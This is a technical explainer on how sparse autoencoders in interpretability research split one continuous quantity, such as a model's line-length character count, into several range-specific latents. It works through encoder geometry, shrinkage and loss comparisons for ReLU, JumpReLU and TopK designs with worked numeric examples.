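# How sparse autoencoders split one continuous quantity into several range-specific latents

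## Background: features, intensity and sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one. It breaks that activity into many parts, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers hope that people can interpret each part as one property of the text the larger model is processing. Ideally, each property has a single part, whose strength shows how strongly the property is present. But for some continuous quantities, the autoencoder uses several parts, each of which responds to only a limited range of values.

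In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to end a line in fixed-width text. To do this, the model has to track how many characters are already on the current line. The researchers used a crosscoder, a close relative of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers of a model. At the last word of one prompt, they found two active units, one that fires at roughly 35 to 55 characters and another that fires at roughly 45 to 65. A researcher who saw only the first could easily mistake it for a detector of medium-length lines, when it is one part of the model's running character count.

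### Features as directions

At each layer, a language model holds a list of numbers, called the activation vector x, for every token (piece of text) it processes. If x has n entries, it can be pictured as an arrow from the origin to a point in n-dimensional space. In the simple account given in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), each feature, or property the model represents, has its own direction, and x is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by that feature's strength.

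Only n directions in such a space can be at right angles to one another. But a model can represent far more than n features if their directions overlap only slightly and few of them are present at once. Researchers call this superposition. It is one explanation for why many neurons respond to several unrelated things.

### The autoencoder and its loss

A sparse autoencoder tries to undo the packing. It consists of an encoder and a decoder:

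f(x) = σ(Wx + b)

x̂ = Df(x) + c

The encoder multiplies x by a matrix W with M rows, where M is much larger than n, and adds a bias to each of the M results to get the pre-activations. The function σ sets most of these to zero and leaves none negative. Each of the M hidden units is a latent, and fᵢ(x) is the activation of latent i. The decoder multiplies each column of D by the activation of its latent, then adds up the results and a constant vector c to get x̂, its reconstruction of the input. So each latent i has a row of W that determines when it is active, and a column dᵢ of D, its decoder direction, that is added to the reconstruction, scaled by the activation.

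Much of the literature also calls latents "features". *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), an open collection of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, uses "latent" only for what the autoencoder learns and "feature" only for what the language model is supposed to represent. The distinction is especially useful here because a feature split across five latents is hard to describe if both are called "features".

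Training usually minimises a loss with two terms:

L(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x))

The first term is the squared distance between the input and its reconstruction. The second term, λS, penalizes the use of latents. S is the sum of the activations under an L1 penalty and the number of active latents under an L0 penalty. The L1 version is easier to train because it changes smoothly with each activation, but training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening the decoder directions to match. To prevent this, *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses the usual remedy of fixing every decoder direction dᵢ at length 1.

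Designs differ mainly in σ. The earliest language-model autoencoders used the ReLU, which returns the pre-activation z if it is positive and zero otherwise, together with an L1 penalty. The JumpReLU returns z only if it exceeds a positive threshold θ, learned separately for each latent, and zero otherwise. In *Jumping Ahead*, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) trained JumpReLU autoencoders with an L0 penalty, which counts active latents. This count jumps when a latent crosses its threshold and is flat everywhere else, so gradient descent has no slope to follow. They therefore estimated the slope of the average loss from inputs whose pre-activations fall very close to a threshold.

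A TopK autoencoder keeps the k largest pre-activations for each input and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no sparsity penalty. It trains on reconstruction error plus, in practice, a small term that keeps latents from going permanently inactive. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, used this method to train an autoencoder with 16 million latents on the activations of GPT-4. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, instead kept the B × k largest activations across a batch of B inputs, which lets the number of active latents vary by input. In their test, some inputs used a single latent and others used more than 80. After training, there is no batch to compare against, so a single fixed threshold is used instead and the encoder becomes a JumpReLU.

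These objectives don't require one latent per feature. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with k = 1 could reconstruct every input perfectly by placing latents densely throughout the space, and that the result would be "completely structure-less and uninteresting". Researchers hope that the trade-off between error and sparsity will produce one latent per feature, but whether it does depends on how the model has stored the feature.

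### Shrinkage, and why newer designs separate detecting from measuring

The L1 penalty distorts intensity, meaning how strongly a feature is present, stored as length along its direction. Take a single feature with direction d, of length 1, present at intensity a, so that x = ad. Let one latent have d as its decoder direction, and set the constant c to zero. If the latent outputs z, the loss is

(a − z)² + λz

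Its slope with respect to z is −2(a − z) + λ, which is zero at

z = a − λ/2

If a is smaller than λ/2, the loss increases as z rises from zero, so the best output is zero. Above λ/2, the best output is always λ/2 below the true intensity. With λ = 1, a feature of intensity 10 is reconstructed as 9.5 and a feature of intensity 1 as 0.5, even though an exact reconstruction was possible. Weaker features therefore lose a larger fraction of their intensity. A single ReLU latent with encoder row d and bias −λ/2 can produce the best output at every value of a.

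The constant depends on how one writes the loss. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) puts a factor of 1/2 in front of the squared error, which makes the shortfall λ. The Alignment Forum post *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* works through the same one-latent case but divides the squared error by the number of dimensions n, which makes the shortfall nλ/2.

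The post also reports measurements on Pythia-70m, a small open language model with six layers. The reconstructions averaged 84 to 89 per cent of the length of the original vectors in the first five layers and over 99 per cent in the last. The one-latent derivation does not fully explain the shrinkage. It implies that how often a feature occurs should not affect how much it shrinks, but in the layer the post examines closely, latents that fired more often needed markedly more rescaling afterwards.

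Shrinkage arises because fᵢ(x) represents both whether a feature is present, by being above zero, and how strongly, by its size. Only presence needs a sparsity penalty, so the gated autoencoder of Rajamanoharan and colleagues computes an on-or-off gate and a magnitude for each latent, and applies the L1 penalty only to the gate. It needed about half as many active latents as the standard design for comparable reconstruction. Rajamanoharan and colleagues saved parameters by having the gate and magnitude share encoder directions, and with that sharing the gated encoder is mathematically a JumpReLU encoder.

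*Jumping Ahead* gives a further reason for an independent threshold. A latent's pre-activation may be high when its feature is present and low when the feature is absent, but the low values can be slightly above zero. A ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the bias removes them but also reduces every correct activation by the same amount. Rajamanoharan and colleagues set the JumpReLU's threshold above the false positives, which removes them and leaves correct activations at full size. TopK also avoids shrinkage, because it has no L1 penalty. In May 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues described JumpReLU, TopK and BatchTopK as the state of the art in efficiency, but still treated L1 shrinkage as a problem worth solving for designs without a hard cut-off.

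### Rays and feature manifolds

So far a feature has been a single direction. Chris Olah, in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), revised that picture. He conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had run together two claims, that features are one-dimensional and that they behave linearly in the mathematical sense, and he kept the second as the one that matters. On his account a representation is linear if it meets two conditions:

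- *Composition as addition.* When several features are present, the activation vector is the sum of their separate vectors.
- *Intensity as scaling.* When a feature is present more strongly, its vector is the same vector multiplied by a larger number.

Neither condition limits a feature to one direction. The values of a feature such as the day of the week could lie along a curve, and Olah calls such a curve or surface a feature manifold. Scaling any point on it traces a ray from the origin along which only intensity changes, so a change of meaning requires a change of angle. Weak and strong versions of "Tuesday" lie on the same ray, and "Wednesday" lies on another. Olah suggests that finding the vector for "midnight on Tuesday" between those two rays would be some evidence that the day of the week is one continuous feature rather than a set of separate features that happen to occur together.

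Olah also describes a feature manifold as something like an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features, none of them privileged. If that is right, such a feature has no correct number of latents, and the number it gets depends on the capacity of the autoencoder. Olah presented all this tentatively and expected the definitions to change. The vocabulary is still unsettled. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) distinguishes several claims that are all called "linear representation", and agrees with Olah that a linear feature need not be one-dimensional.

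Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, put the same distinction into a formula. They write the activation vector as a sum over the features present,

x = ρ₁v₁ + ρ₂v₂ + …

where each ρ is a positive number for how strongly the feature is present, and each v is a vector of length 1 whose direction gives the feature's value. In the older picture v never changes.

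"One continuous quantity" can therefore mean two things. It may mean ρ, a length on a ray. For example, a model might store the warmth of a review as a vector that is longer for warmer praise. It may also mean the position of v on a curve, where counts of 40 and 60 characters are vectors of similar length that point in different directions. One decoder direction fits every point on a ray but only one place on a bending curve, so an argument about how autoencoders treat the first kind of quantity may not hold for the second.

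The length of a vector along a ray can encode a feature's value rather than how strongly the feature is present. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls such features value-coding and distinguishes them from presence-coding ones. The cases are easy to confuse because a temperature stored as a value-coding feature would still lie on a ray, so its geometry would be the same for an autoencoder as that of the warmth of a review.

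The other source of confusion is the linear probe, a regression that researchers fit to read a quantity off the activation vector. A successful probe does not show that the quantity lies on a ray. For example, Modell and colleagues represent a value z between 0 and 1 by a vector of length 1 in the plane of two perpendicular directions, v₀ and v₁. The component along v₁ is proportional to z, and the component along v₀ keeps the length at 1. The points form an arc and the angle carries all the information, yet projecting onto v₁ returns z up to a constant factor. They also suggest that a model might bend the curve further because later layers may need to read z², z³ and so on by linear projection too, which requires more dimensions.

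### Other kinds of splitting

Splitting by range divides the values of one ordered quantity among several latents, as in the character count. Subtype splitting divides a category into kinds. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry" latents in a larger autoencoder, and reports separate latents for words that begin with a lowercase and an uppercase L. In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire on some inputs because a more specific latent already represents the general feature there. For example, a latent for "starts with S" does not fire on the word "short" because the latent for "short" already writes the "starts with S" direction, so the autoencoder needs one fewer active latent.

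## Which input ranges a single latent can cover

An autoencoder can split a quantity into bands only if its encoder can turn a latent on at one value and off again at a higher one. ReLU and JumpReLU encoders cannot do this for a quantity stored along a straight line, whatever their weights, but they can easily do it for one stored along a curve.

### Straight lines

Suppose that raising a quantity a moves the activation vector along a fixed direction d of length 1:

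x = p + ad

The vector p stands for everything else in the activation vector. If p is zero, the line is a ray from the origin. Write wᵢ for row i of the encoder matrix W and bᵢ for its bias. The pre-activation of latent i is then

zᵢ = wᵢ·(p + ad) + bᵢ = (wᵢ·d)a + (wᵢ·p + bᵢ)

Neither of the last two brackets depends on a. Calling them mᵢ and qᵢ gives zᵢ = mᵢa + qᵢ, which is a straight line when plotted against a. The latent is active when zᵢ exceeds a cut-off θᵢ, which is zero for a ReLU and positive for a JumpReLU. There are three cases:

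- If mᵢ is positive, the latent is active at every a above (θᵢ − qᵢ)/mᵢ.
- If mᵢ is negative, the latent is active at every a below that value.
- If mᵢ is zero, changing a makes no difference.

A latent's pre-activation is a linear function of the quantity a, so it crosses the activation threshold at most once. A latent that activates as a rises therefore stays active at all higher values. For example, a ReLU latent with pre-activation 2a − 6 activates once a exceeds 3. It outputs 2 at a = 4 and 14 at a = 10.

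This limits how several latents can cover the line. Latents with positive slopes have nested active ranges. If three of them turn on at 2, 5 and 8, a value of 9 activates all three. If two latents have slopes of opposite sign, one might be active above 3 and the other below 7. Both are then active only between 3 and 7, so together they identify a band that neither identifies alone.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this. A single ReLU latent can pick out a set of inputs exactly only if the set's convex hull, the smallest convex shape containing it, does not overlap the convex hull of all the other inputs. The middle of a straight line fails this test because it lies between the low and high values, and so inside their convex hull. The condition is weaker for a group of latents that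 must all be active together, because the set's convex hull only has to avoid the other inputs themselves. Whole-number counts meet this weaker condition because there are gaps between them.

A half-line can look like a band because real quantities have a smallest and a largest value. If a runs from 0 to 10, a latent active above 8 covers only the top of the range. A latent can also cover only the bottom, but on a ray, a latent active from a = 0 to a = 2 is also active when the feature is absent, so it fires on most inputs unless something else in them turns it off. A band in the interior of the range is better evidence that the quantity does not lie on a straight line, or that the encoder is of another type.

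The vector p varies between inputs, which shifts the value of a at which a latent turns on. If p is unrelated to a, this variation still cannot produce a band. The tuning curve of a latent with a positive slope is then an average of many curves that never fall, so it never falls either.

### Curves and correlated features

As Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) note in *Projecting Assumptions*, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active in a half-space, the region on one side of a flat boundary. The boundary can cross a straight line only once, but it can cross a curve twice, so a latent can be active on just the segment of a curve between two points.

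Suppose a quantity's values lie on a circle of radius 1, and the encoder row of latent i has length 1 and points at angle φᵢ. The row's dot product with an input at angle φ is cos(φ − φᵢ), so a latent with threshold t is active within arccos t of its own direction. A threshold of 0.5 gives 60 degrees on either side, and 0.924 gives 22.5 degrees. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU autoencoders on points from such a circle. Their plots for 4, 8 and 24 latents show each latent firing on its own arc.

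ReLU and JumpReLU latents with the same threshold t are active on the same arc but give different outputs along it. A ReLU with bias −t outputs cos(φ − φᵢ) − t, which is highest in the middle of the arc and falls to zero at both ends. If the arc extends 7.5 degrees on either side of the middle, t is about 0.991 and the output peaks at 0.009. Raising that peak to 1 requires an encoder row and bias about 117 times larger. A JumpReLU with the same threshold outputs between 0.991 and 1 across the arc.

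A second feature that varies with the quantity can also produce a band. Let its direction be e and its intensity g(a), and write uᵢ for wᵢ·e. The pre-activation becomes

zᵢ = mᵢa + uᵢg(a) + qᵢ

Correlation alone is not enough. If g(a) is a straight-line function of a, so is zᵢ, and the latent is still limited to a half-line. But suppose g(a) = a², one of the higher powers that Modell and colleagues suggest a model might store. A latent with m = 10, u = −1 and q = −21 then has the pre-activation

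10a − a² − 21 = (a − 3)(7 − a)

which is positive only between 3 and 7. The points (a, a²) lie on a parabola, so the second feature has turned the line into a curve.

The second feature may also be binary. For example, a model might store temperature along a straight line and have a separate feature for the word "mild", which mostly appears in texts about temperatures from 15 to 20 degrees. A latent for "mild" would have a band-shaped tuning curve for temperature, even though the autoencoder had not split the temperature feature.

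### Normalising vector length

Rescaling every vector to the same length turns most straight lines into arcs. To see this, choose p perpendicular to d, which is always possible because any part of p along d only shifts the zero point of a. If p has length h, then p + ad has length √(h² + a²). Dividing by that length gives

(p + ad)/√(h² + a²) = cos φ (p/h) + sin φ d, where tan φ = a/h

The result has length 1 for every a, and it turns from p towards d as a grows. Zhang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Sphere Retraction Normalizations*, use the same projection to keep a model's internal vectors at constant length from layer to layer. There too, the angle of rotation is the arctangent of the ratio between the two lengths.

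Latents spaced at equal angles would cover wider bands of the quantity as it grows. With h = 10, successive arcs of 15 degrees cover values of a from 0 to 2.7, 2.7 to 5.8, 5.8 to 10, 10 to 17.3, 17.3 to 37.3, and everything above 37.3. If h is zero, the line is an exact ray, so normalising maps every positive value of a to the same point and erases the quantity.

Language models normalise their own activations. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes one common method, LayerNorm, as removing the part of a vector that is equal across all entries and rescaling the rest to length √n, where n is the number of entries. But in the widespread "pre-norm" design, each sub-layer normalises only the copy it reads. The residual stream, which is the running total passed between layers, still varies in length, and many autoencoders train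 on it.

Preprocessing can therefore determine whether an autoencoder receives a line or an arc. Gao and colleagues subtracted the mean of each vector's entries and rescaled every vector to length 1. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead scaled activations by their average length across the data. This multiplies every vector by the same constant, so straight lines stay straight and vectors still differ in length.

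### Competition under TopK

A TopK latent has to beat other latents, so it can go off because a competitor has overtaken it. This makes a band possible even on a straight line. Take an exact ray, x = ad, and three latents with k = 1 and the pre-activations

z₁ = 0.5a + 1, z₂ = a, z₃ = 1.5a − 2

Setting z₁ = z₂ gives a = 2, and setting z₂ = z₃ gives a = 4. Latent 1 has the largest pre-activation when a is below 2, latent 2 when a is between 2 and 4, and latent 3 when a is above 4. Latent 2 is therefore active only between 2 and 4, even though its pre-activation keeps increasing with a.

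If each latent's decoder direction is d and the decoder's constant is zero, the reconstruction is the winning pre-activation:

| a | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ | Active latent | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5.5 | 3 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 4 | 6 | 7 | 3 | 1 |

The band is possible, but it makes the reconstruction worse. If a is spread evenly from 0 to 6, the mean squared error with the band is 2/9. Latent 2 alone would reconstruct every value exactly, also with one active latent per input.

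Changing the decoder would not remove the conflict. Let sᵢ be the component of latent i's decoder direction along d, and c₀ the component of the decoder's constant. To reconstruct the ray exactly over some range, latent i needs

sᵢ(mᵢa + qᵢ) + c₀ = a

throughout that range, so its pre-activation has to be a multiple of a − c₀. If two different latents both meet this condition, their pre-activations are equal only at a = c₀, where both are zero. Neither can overtake the other anywhere else. With k = 1, then, at most two latents can divide a ray and still reconstruct it exactly, one facing up from c₀ and the other facing down. There is no room for a band in the middle.

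Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025), in *SplInterp*, describe TopK competition in any number of dimensions. With k = 1, the winning latent is the one with the smallest value of

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ, where αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖²

The latent with the largest pre-activation wᵢ·x + bᵢ is the one with the smallest ‖x − wᵢ‖² − ‖wᵢ‖² − 2bᵢ, because this expression expands to ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ) and ‖x‖² is the same for every latent. Each latent therefore has the largest pre-activation on the inputs nearest to its encoder row wᵢ, after an adjustment that depends on its bias and the row's norm. The region where a given latent is largest is convex, so a straight line passes through it at most once.

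For larger k, Budd and colleagues show that the inputs activating any particular set of k latents also form a convex region. But one latent belongs to many such sets, so the full range of inputs that activate it can have a gap. For example, with k = 2, three latents could have pre-activations 2, 5 − a and a + 1, for a between 0 and 5. The first latent is among the top two when a is below 1 or above 3. Between those values, both other pre-activations exceed 2, so the first latent is inactive. Zhang, Lin and colleagues use the term "rank interference" for cases like this, where higher-scoring latents switch off a latent whose own pre-activation is positive.

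While a BatchTopK autoencoder is training, competition between latents can restrict a latent to a band of input values. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this competition. If the inputs lie on a straight line, each latent can then cover only a half-line, meaning all values above some cutoff or all values below it.

An encoder based on distance avoids both the half-line limit and the reconstruction error. Hindupur and colleagues designed one called SpaDE. Each of its latents has a prototype, which is a point in activation space, and is active only for inputs close enough to that point compared with the other prototypes. The activations add up to 1. Suppose the prototypes sit along a straight line at equal spacing Δ, the decoder vectors are the same points, and SpaDE's scaling parameter is 1/Δ². A value a quarter of the way from one prototype to the next then activates the nearer one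 at 0.75 and the farther one at 0.25. The average of the two prototypes, weighted by these activations, is exactly the input. SpaDE can therefore cover a straight line with range-specific latents and reconstruct it exactly, which a ReLU or JumpReLU encoder cannot do.

### How vector length changes a latent's range

The circle above had a radius of 1 throughout. On a feature manifold that also varies in intensity, the same value can appear at many distances from the origin. At radius r, the product of a length-1 encoder row and the input is r cos(φ − φᵢ), so a latent with threshold t is active within

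arccos(t/r)

of its own direction. If r is less than t, the latent is never active.

Suppose 24 JumpReLU latents divide a circle of radius 1 into equal bands. Each latent must cover 7.5 degrees on either side of its band's center, which requires a threshold of cos 7.5°, or about 0.991. With eight latents, each would need to cover 22.5 degrees on either side, which requires a threshold of about 0.924. The table shows how far each kind of latent reaches when the radius changes.

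| Radius | Threshold 0.991 | Threshold 0.924 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | never active | never active | 90° |
| 0.95 | never active | 13.5° | 90° |
| 1 | 7.5° | 22.5° | 90° |
| 1.05 | 19.2° | 28.4° | 90° |
| 2 | 60.3° | 62.5° | 90° |

In a plane, a ReLU or JumpReLU latent cannot cover a narrow range of angles that stays the same at every radius. A vector 1 per cent shorter than expected activates none of the 24 latents, and one twice as long activates eight or nine. The coarser set of eight latents is less sensitive to small changes in length. With a zero threshold, the range doesn't depend on radius, but each latent covers half the circle. In toy training runs by Michaud and colleagues, letting the radius vary between 0.5 and 2 stopped the tiling.

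Narrow latents are also sensitive to other features. The pre-activation at the centre of a 7.5-degree band exceeds the threshold by less than 0.009. If another feature is present with intensity 1 and its direction has a cosine of 0.02 with the encoder row, it raises the pre-activation by 0.02, so the latent reaches 13.7 degrees instead of 7.5. If the cosine is −0.02, the latent does not activate anywhere on the circle.

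A TopK encoder without biases has no threshold, and it selects the same latents whatever the input's length, because doubling an input doubles every pre-activation and leaves their order unchanged. If k = 1 and 24 encoder rows of equal length point in evenly spaced directions in a plane, each latent is selected for inputs within 7.5 degrees of its direction, at any distance from the origin. Such an encoder therefore cannot split a ray from the origin into separate intensity ranges.

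When latents have biases, the winning latent again depends on the input's length. In the three-latent example, a was the length of the vector, and the winner changed at lengths 2 and 4. The TopK encoder of Gao and colleagues has no separate bias for each latent, but it subtracts a learned vector from every input before multiplying by W. The winner therefore depends on the direction from that vector to the input. Hindupur and colleagues describe the resulting regions as unions of pyramids whose tips meet at the learned vector.

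### Receptive fields in trained autoencoders

A latent's receptive field is the region of activation space where the latent is active. Hindupur and colleagues plotted receptive fields for autoencoders trained on six clusters of points in a plane. The clusters were 60 degrees apart and lay alternately at distances 1 and 3 from the origin. For each cluster, they computed F1 scores, which combine precision (the fraction of the points activating a latent that belong to the cluster) with recall (the fraction of the cluster's points that activate the latent).

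ReLU and JumpReLU latents had an F1 score of 1 on an outer cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inner one. Along the inner cluster's direction, that cluster lies at distance 1 and its two outer neighbours lie at 3 cos 60° = 1.5, so a half-plane that faces the inner cluster squarely also contains both neighbours. Its precision is one third and its recall is 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.5. A tilted half-plane could exclude one neighbour and score two thirds, but neither ReLU nor JumpReLU reached that. TopK scored about the same on both clusters, though not especially well on either, and SpaDE scored 1 on both.

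Bhalla and colleagues made similar plots for a real model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, using its representation of the days of the week. They sampled points throughout the space spanned by the three directions in which the activations varied most, including points away from the curve of days. They ran each point through the autoencoder and coloured it by its most active latent. In every architecture, different latents were most active around different days. Angle separated the TopK regions, and flat planes separated the regions of the autoencoder with an L1 penalty, much as the encoder equations predict.

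These plots are weaker evidence about the range each latent covers. They colour each point by its most active latent, so they show one latent per point even when the autoencoder's latents do not compete. The boundary between two ReLU latents in such a plot is where their pre-activations are equal. If neither latent had a bias, this boundary would pass through the origin, and the plot would show separation by angle for a ReLU autoencoder too. The colouring also hides overlap between latents. The smallest k that Bhalla and colleagues used for their TopK autoencoders was 64, so 63 other latents may be active at each point, and some of them could be active for every day of the week.

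## When splitting a quantity lowers the training loss

An encoder that can form bands will learn them only if they lower the training loss. Whether they do depends on both the penalty and how the model stores the quantity. The loss is again ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), and every decoder direction has length 1.

The L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the activations. If the decoder's constant is zero, the reconstruction x̂ is a sum of decoder directions, each multiplied by its activation. Placed end to end, these vectors form a path from the origin to x̂ whose length is the sum of the activations. No path is shorter than the straight line, so the activations in an exact reconstruction of x must add up to at least ‖x‖. The sum equals ‖x‖ only if every active latent's decoder direction points the same way as x. One latent can meet this condition at every value on a ray, but at only one value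 on a curve such as an arc around the origin.

### Rays

Suppose that x = ad and that several latents share the decoder direction d. If s is the sum of their activations, the L1 loss is

(a − s)² + λs

The loss depends only on s, and the best s is a − λ/2, as it was for a single latent. If one could choose the activations freely, the loss would be the same whether one latent output all of s, five latents shared it equally, or one latent handled values of a below 5 and another handled the rest.

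Splitting by range raises the loss when a real encoder computes the activations, because it can't choose them freely. Plotted against a, the output of a ReLU latent is zero on one side of its threshold and a sloping line on the other, so the graph bends upward at the threshold. Adding more ReLU latents can't cancel this bend, because their graphs also bend upward. But the best total, a − λ/2, is a straight line for all values above λ/2, so any latent that switches on or off above λ/2 makes the total differ from this line somewhere. For example, a second latent that switches on at a = 5 makes the total too steep from there on. Extra latents leave the loss unchanged only if all the latents switch on at λ/2 and their slopes add up to 1, which makes them duplicates that cover the same range.

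The L0 penalty adds λ to the loss for each active latent, so overlapping latents increase it. A single latent reconstructs a value of 9 exactly, with a penalty of λ. The three nested latents from the earlier example, which switch on at 2, 5 and 8, incur a penalty of 3λ at that value and cannot reconstruct it more accurately. Latents covering adjacent bands without overlap would incur a penalty of λ, the same as a single latent. But a JumpReLU encoder cannot form such bands on a straight line, and a TopK encoder can form them only by adding reconstruction error. So none of the common designs lowers its loss by splitting the range of an exact ray.

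### Quantities that are always present

The result changes if the quantity is present on every input, because the decoder's constant can then supply a typical value. Suppose a is spread evenly between 0 and 1. With the constant at zero, one latent reconstructs every value exactly and has a mean activation of 0.5. If the constant is 0.5d instead, the latents only have to supply the difference from 0.5. This difference can be negative but activations cannot, so exact reconstruction takes two latents. One has decoder direction d and outputs a − 0.5 when a is above 0.5. The other has decoder direction −d and outputs 0.5 − a when a is below 0.5. Their combined mean activation is 0.25, which halves the L1 penalty.

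Moving the constant would produce part of this gain even without the second latent. The table gives the mean loss for λ = 0.1 when each latent produces its best output, including the usual shrinkage.

| Design | Constant | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|
| One latent | 0 | 0.048 |
| One latent | 0.27 (its best value) | 0.031 |
| Two opposed latents | 0.5 | 0.023 |

In the middle row, the latent is off for values below about 0.32, so the constant alone approximates all of them. Adding the second latent removes roughly another quarter of the loss.

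The two opposed latents have decoder directions with a cosine of −1. Each covers one half of the range, except for a band in the interior where neither is active. This arrangement is also the only exact way to divide a ray under TopK with k = 1.

An L1 penalty favors opposed pairs only for quantities that are present on most inputs. If the pair reconstructs every value exactly, the penalty is λ times the mean distance between a and the constant, which is smallest when the constant is the median of a. An absent quantity counts as a = 0, so if the quantity is absent on more than half of all inputs, the median is zero. With the constant at zero, the second latent never activates.

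Under an L0 penalty, the benefit of splitting comes from inputs on which neither latent is active. Leaving a latent off lowers the loss if the squared error it would remove is less than λ. If the constant is in the middle of the interval where no latent is active, the best width for that interval is 2√λ, or 0.2 when λ = 0.01. A single latent can be off only at one end of the range, but an opposed pair can both be off in the middle. If the values are evenly spread, the two designs have the same loss. If the values cluster around the middle, the pair has a lower loss because it is off on more inputs.

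In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found many opposed pairs in autoencoders trained on language models. They studied dense latents, defined as those active on more than 10 per cent of tokens. They compared each latent with every other latent by multiplying the cosine between their encoder rows by the cosine between their decoder directions, and took the highest product as the latent's score. Most latents active on more than 30 per cent of tokens scored above 0.9. Two nearly identical latents would also score high, but they found that scores close to 1 came only from latents pointing in opposite directions.

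The pattern appeared in JumpReLU autoencoders from the Gemma Scope collection and in TopK autoencoders that Sun and colleagues trained on GPT-2 and Gemma 2 2B. Neither design has an L1 penalty, so a lower L1 penalty cannot explain these pairs. The L0 argument fits JumpReLU better. It may also apply to TopK, because when both latents in a pair are off for common values, another latent can be among the k active ones. Sun and colleagues tested neither explanation and concluded only that the autoencoder seems to use two latents for one line.

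One experiment tested whether dense latents are an accident of training. It removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B. A new autoencoder trained on what was left learned almost no dense latents. Removing the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents did not have this effect, which suggests that the dense signals come from the language model itself.

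Some dense latents track a continuous quantity, the distance of a token from the start of its sentence, paragraph or context. But a cosine of −1 is not enough to show that a pair of latents divides a continuous quantity, because in the middle layers the active member of an opposed pair often changed when the main topic of the text changed. In one passage, one latent fired on facts about casinos and its partner fired on a search for a buyer.

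### Arcs under an L0 penalty

Suppose a quantity moves evenly along a 45-degree arc of a circle with radius 1. Suppose also that the feature is absent on most inputs, so the decoder's constant has to stay near zero.

One way to represent the arc is to divide it into equal tiles and give each tile a latent whose decoder direction points at its middle. At an angle φ from the middle, the best output is cos φ and the squared error is sin² φ. A JumpReLU latent produces exactly this output if its encoder row is the same as its decoder direction. If a tile extends w radians on either side of its middle, the mean error is

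1/2 − sin(2w)/(4w)

which is close to w²/3 for narrow tiles. Another way is to use two latents with perpendicular decoder directions on either side of the arc. Both are active at every value, and together they reconstruct the whole arc exactly. This is subspace capture.

The table compares these options for an L0 penalty with λ = 0.1.

| Representation | Active latents | Mean error | Mean loss |
|---|---|---|---|
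| One tile | 1 | 0.050 | 0.150 |
| Two tiles | 1 | 0.013 | 0.113 |
| Three tiles | 1 | 0.006 | 0.106 |
| Two perpendicular latents | 2 | 0 | 0.200 |

Splitting the arc lowers the loss, and even a single tile gives a lower loss than an exact reconstruction with two latents. But the gains shrink quickly. The second tile lowers the loss by 0.037 and the third by 0.007. All further tiles together could lower it by at most 0.006 more, because the loss can't fall below the sparsity penalty for one active latent.

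A smaller penalty makes subspace capture more competitive. With λ = 0.01, the exact pair of perpendicular latents has a loss of 0.020, which is lower than the loss for one tile (0.060) or two (0.023) but higher than the loss for three (0.016). For any positive λ, enough tiles will have a lower loss than the pair, because their loss approaches λ as tiles are added, while the pair's loss is always 2λ. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents may still have better uses for the extra ones.

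These comparisons depend on the feature usually being absent. If the arc were present on every input, the decoder's constant could equal the arc's average position. The mean error with no active latents would then be about 0.050, lower than every loss in the table.

### Arcs under an L1 penalty

Under an L1 penalty, two active latents need not cost more than one. What matters is how far the sum of the activations exceeds ‖x‖. At a point on the unit circle midway between two decoder directions that are δ degrees apart, exact reconstruction needs activations that add up to

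1/cos(δ/2)

The minimum is 1. The sum is 8.2 per cent above the minimum if the directions are 45 degrees apart, and 0.9 per cent above it if they are 15 degrees apart. The next table applies this to 4, 8 and 24 latents spaced evenly around a whole circle, the same numbers as in the plots by Michaud and colleagues.

| Latents | Angle between neighbours | Excess at midpoint | Mean excess |
|---|---|---|---|
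| 4 | 90° | 41.4% | 27.3% |
| 8 | 45° | 8.2% | 5.5% |
| 24 | 15° | 0.9% | 0.6% |

As with the L0 penalty, splitting a curve lowers the loss, but most of the benefit comes from the first few latents. Going from 4 latents to 8 lowers the mean penalty by about 17 per cent, while going from 8 to 24 lowers it by less than 5 per cent.

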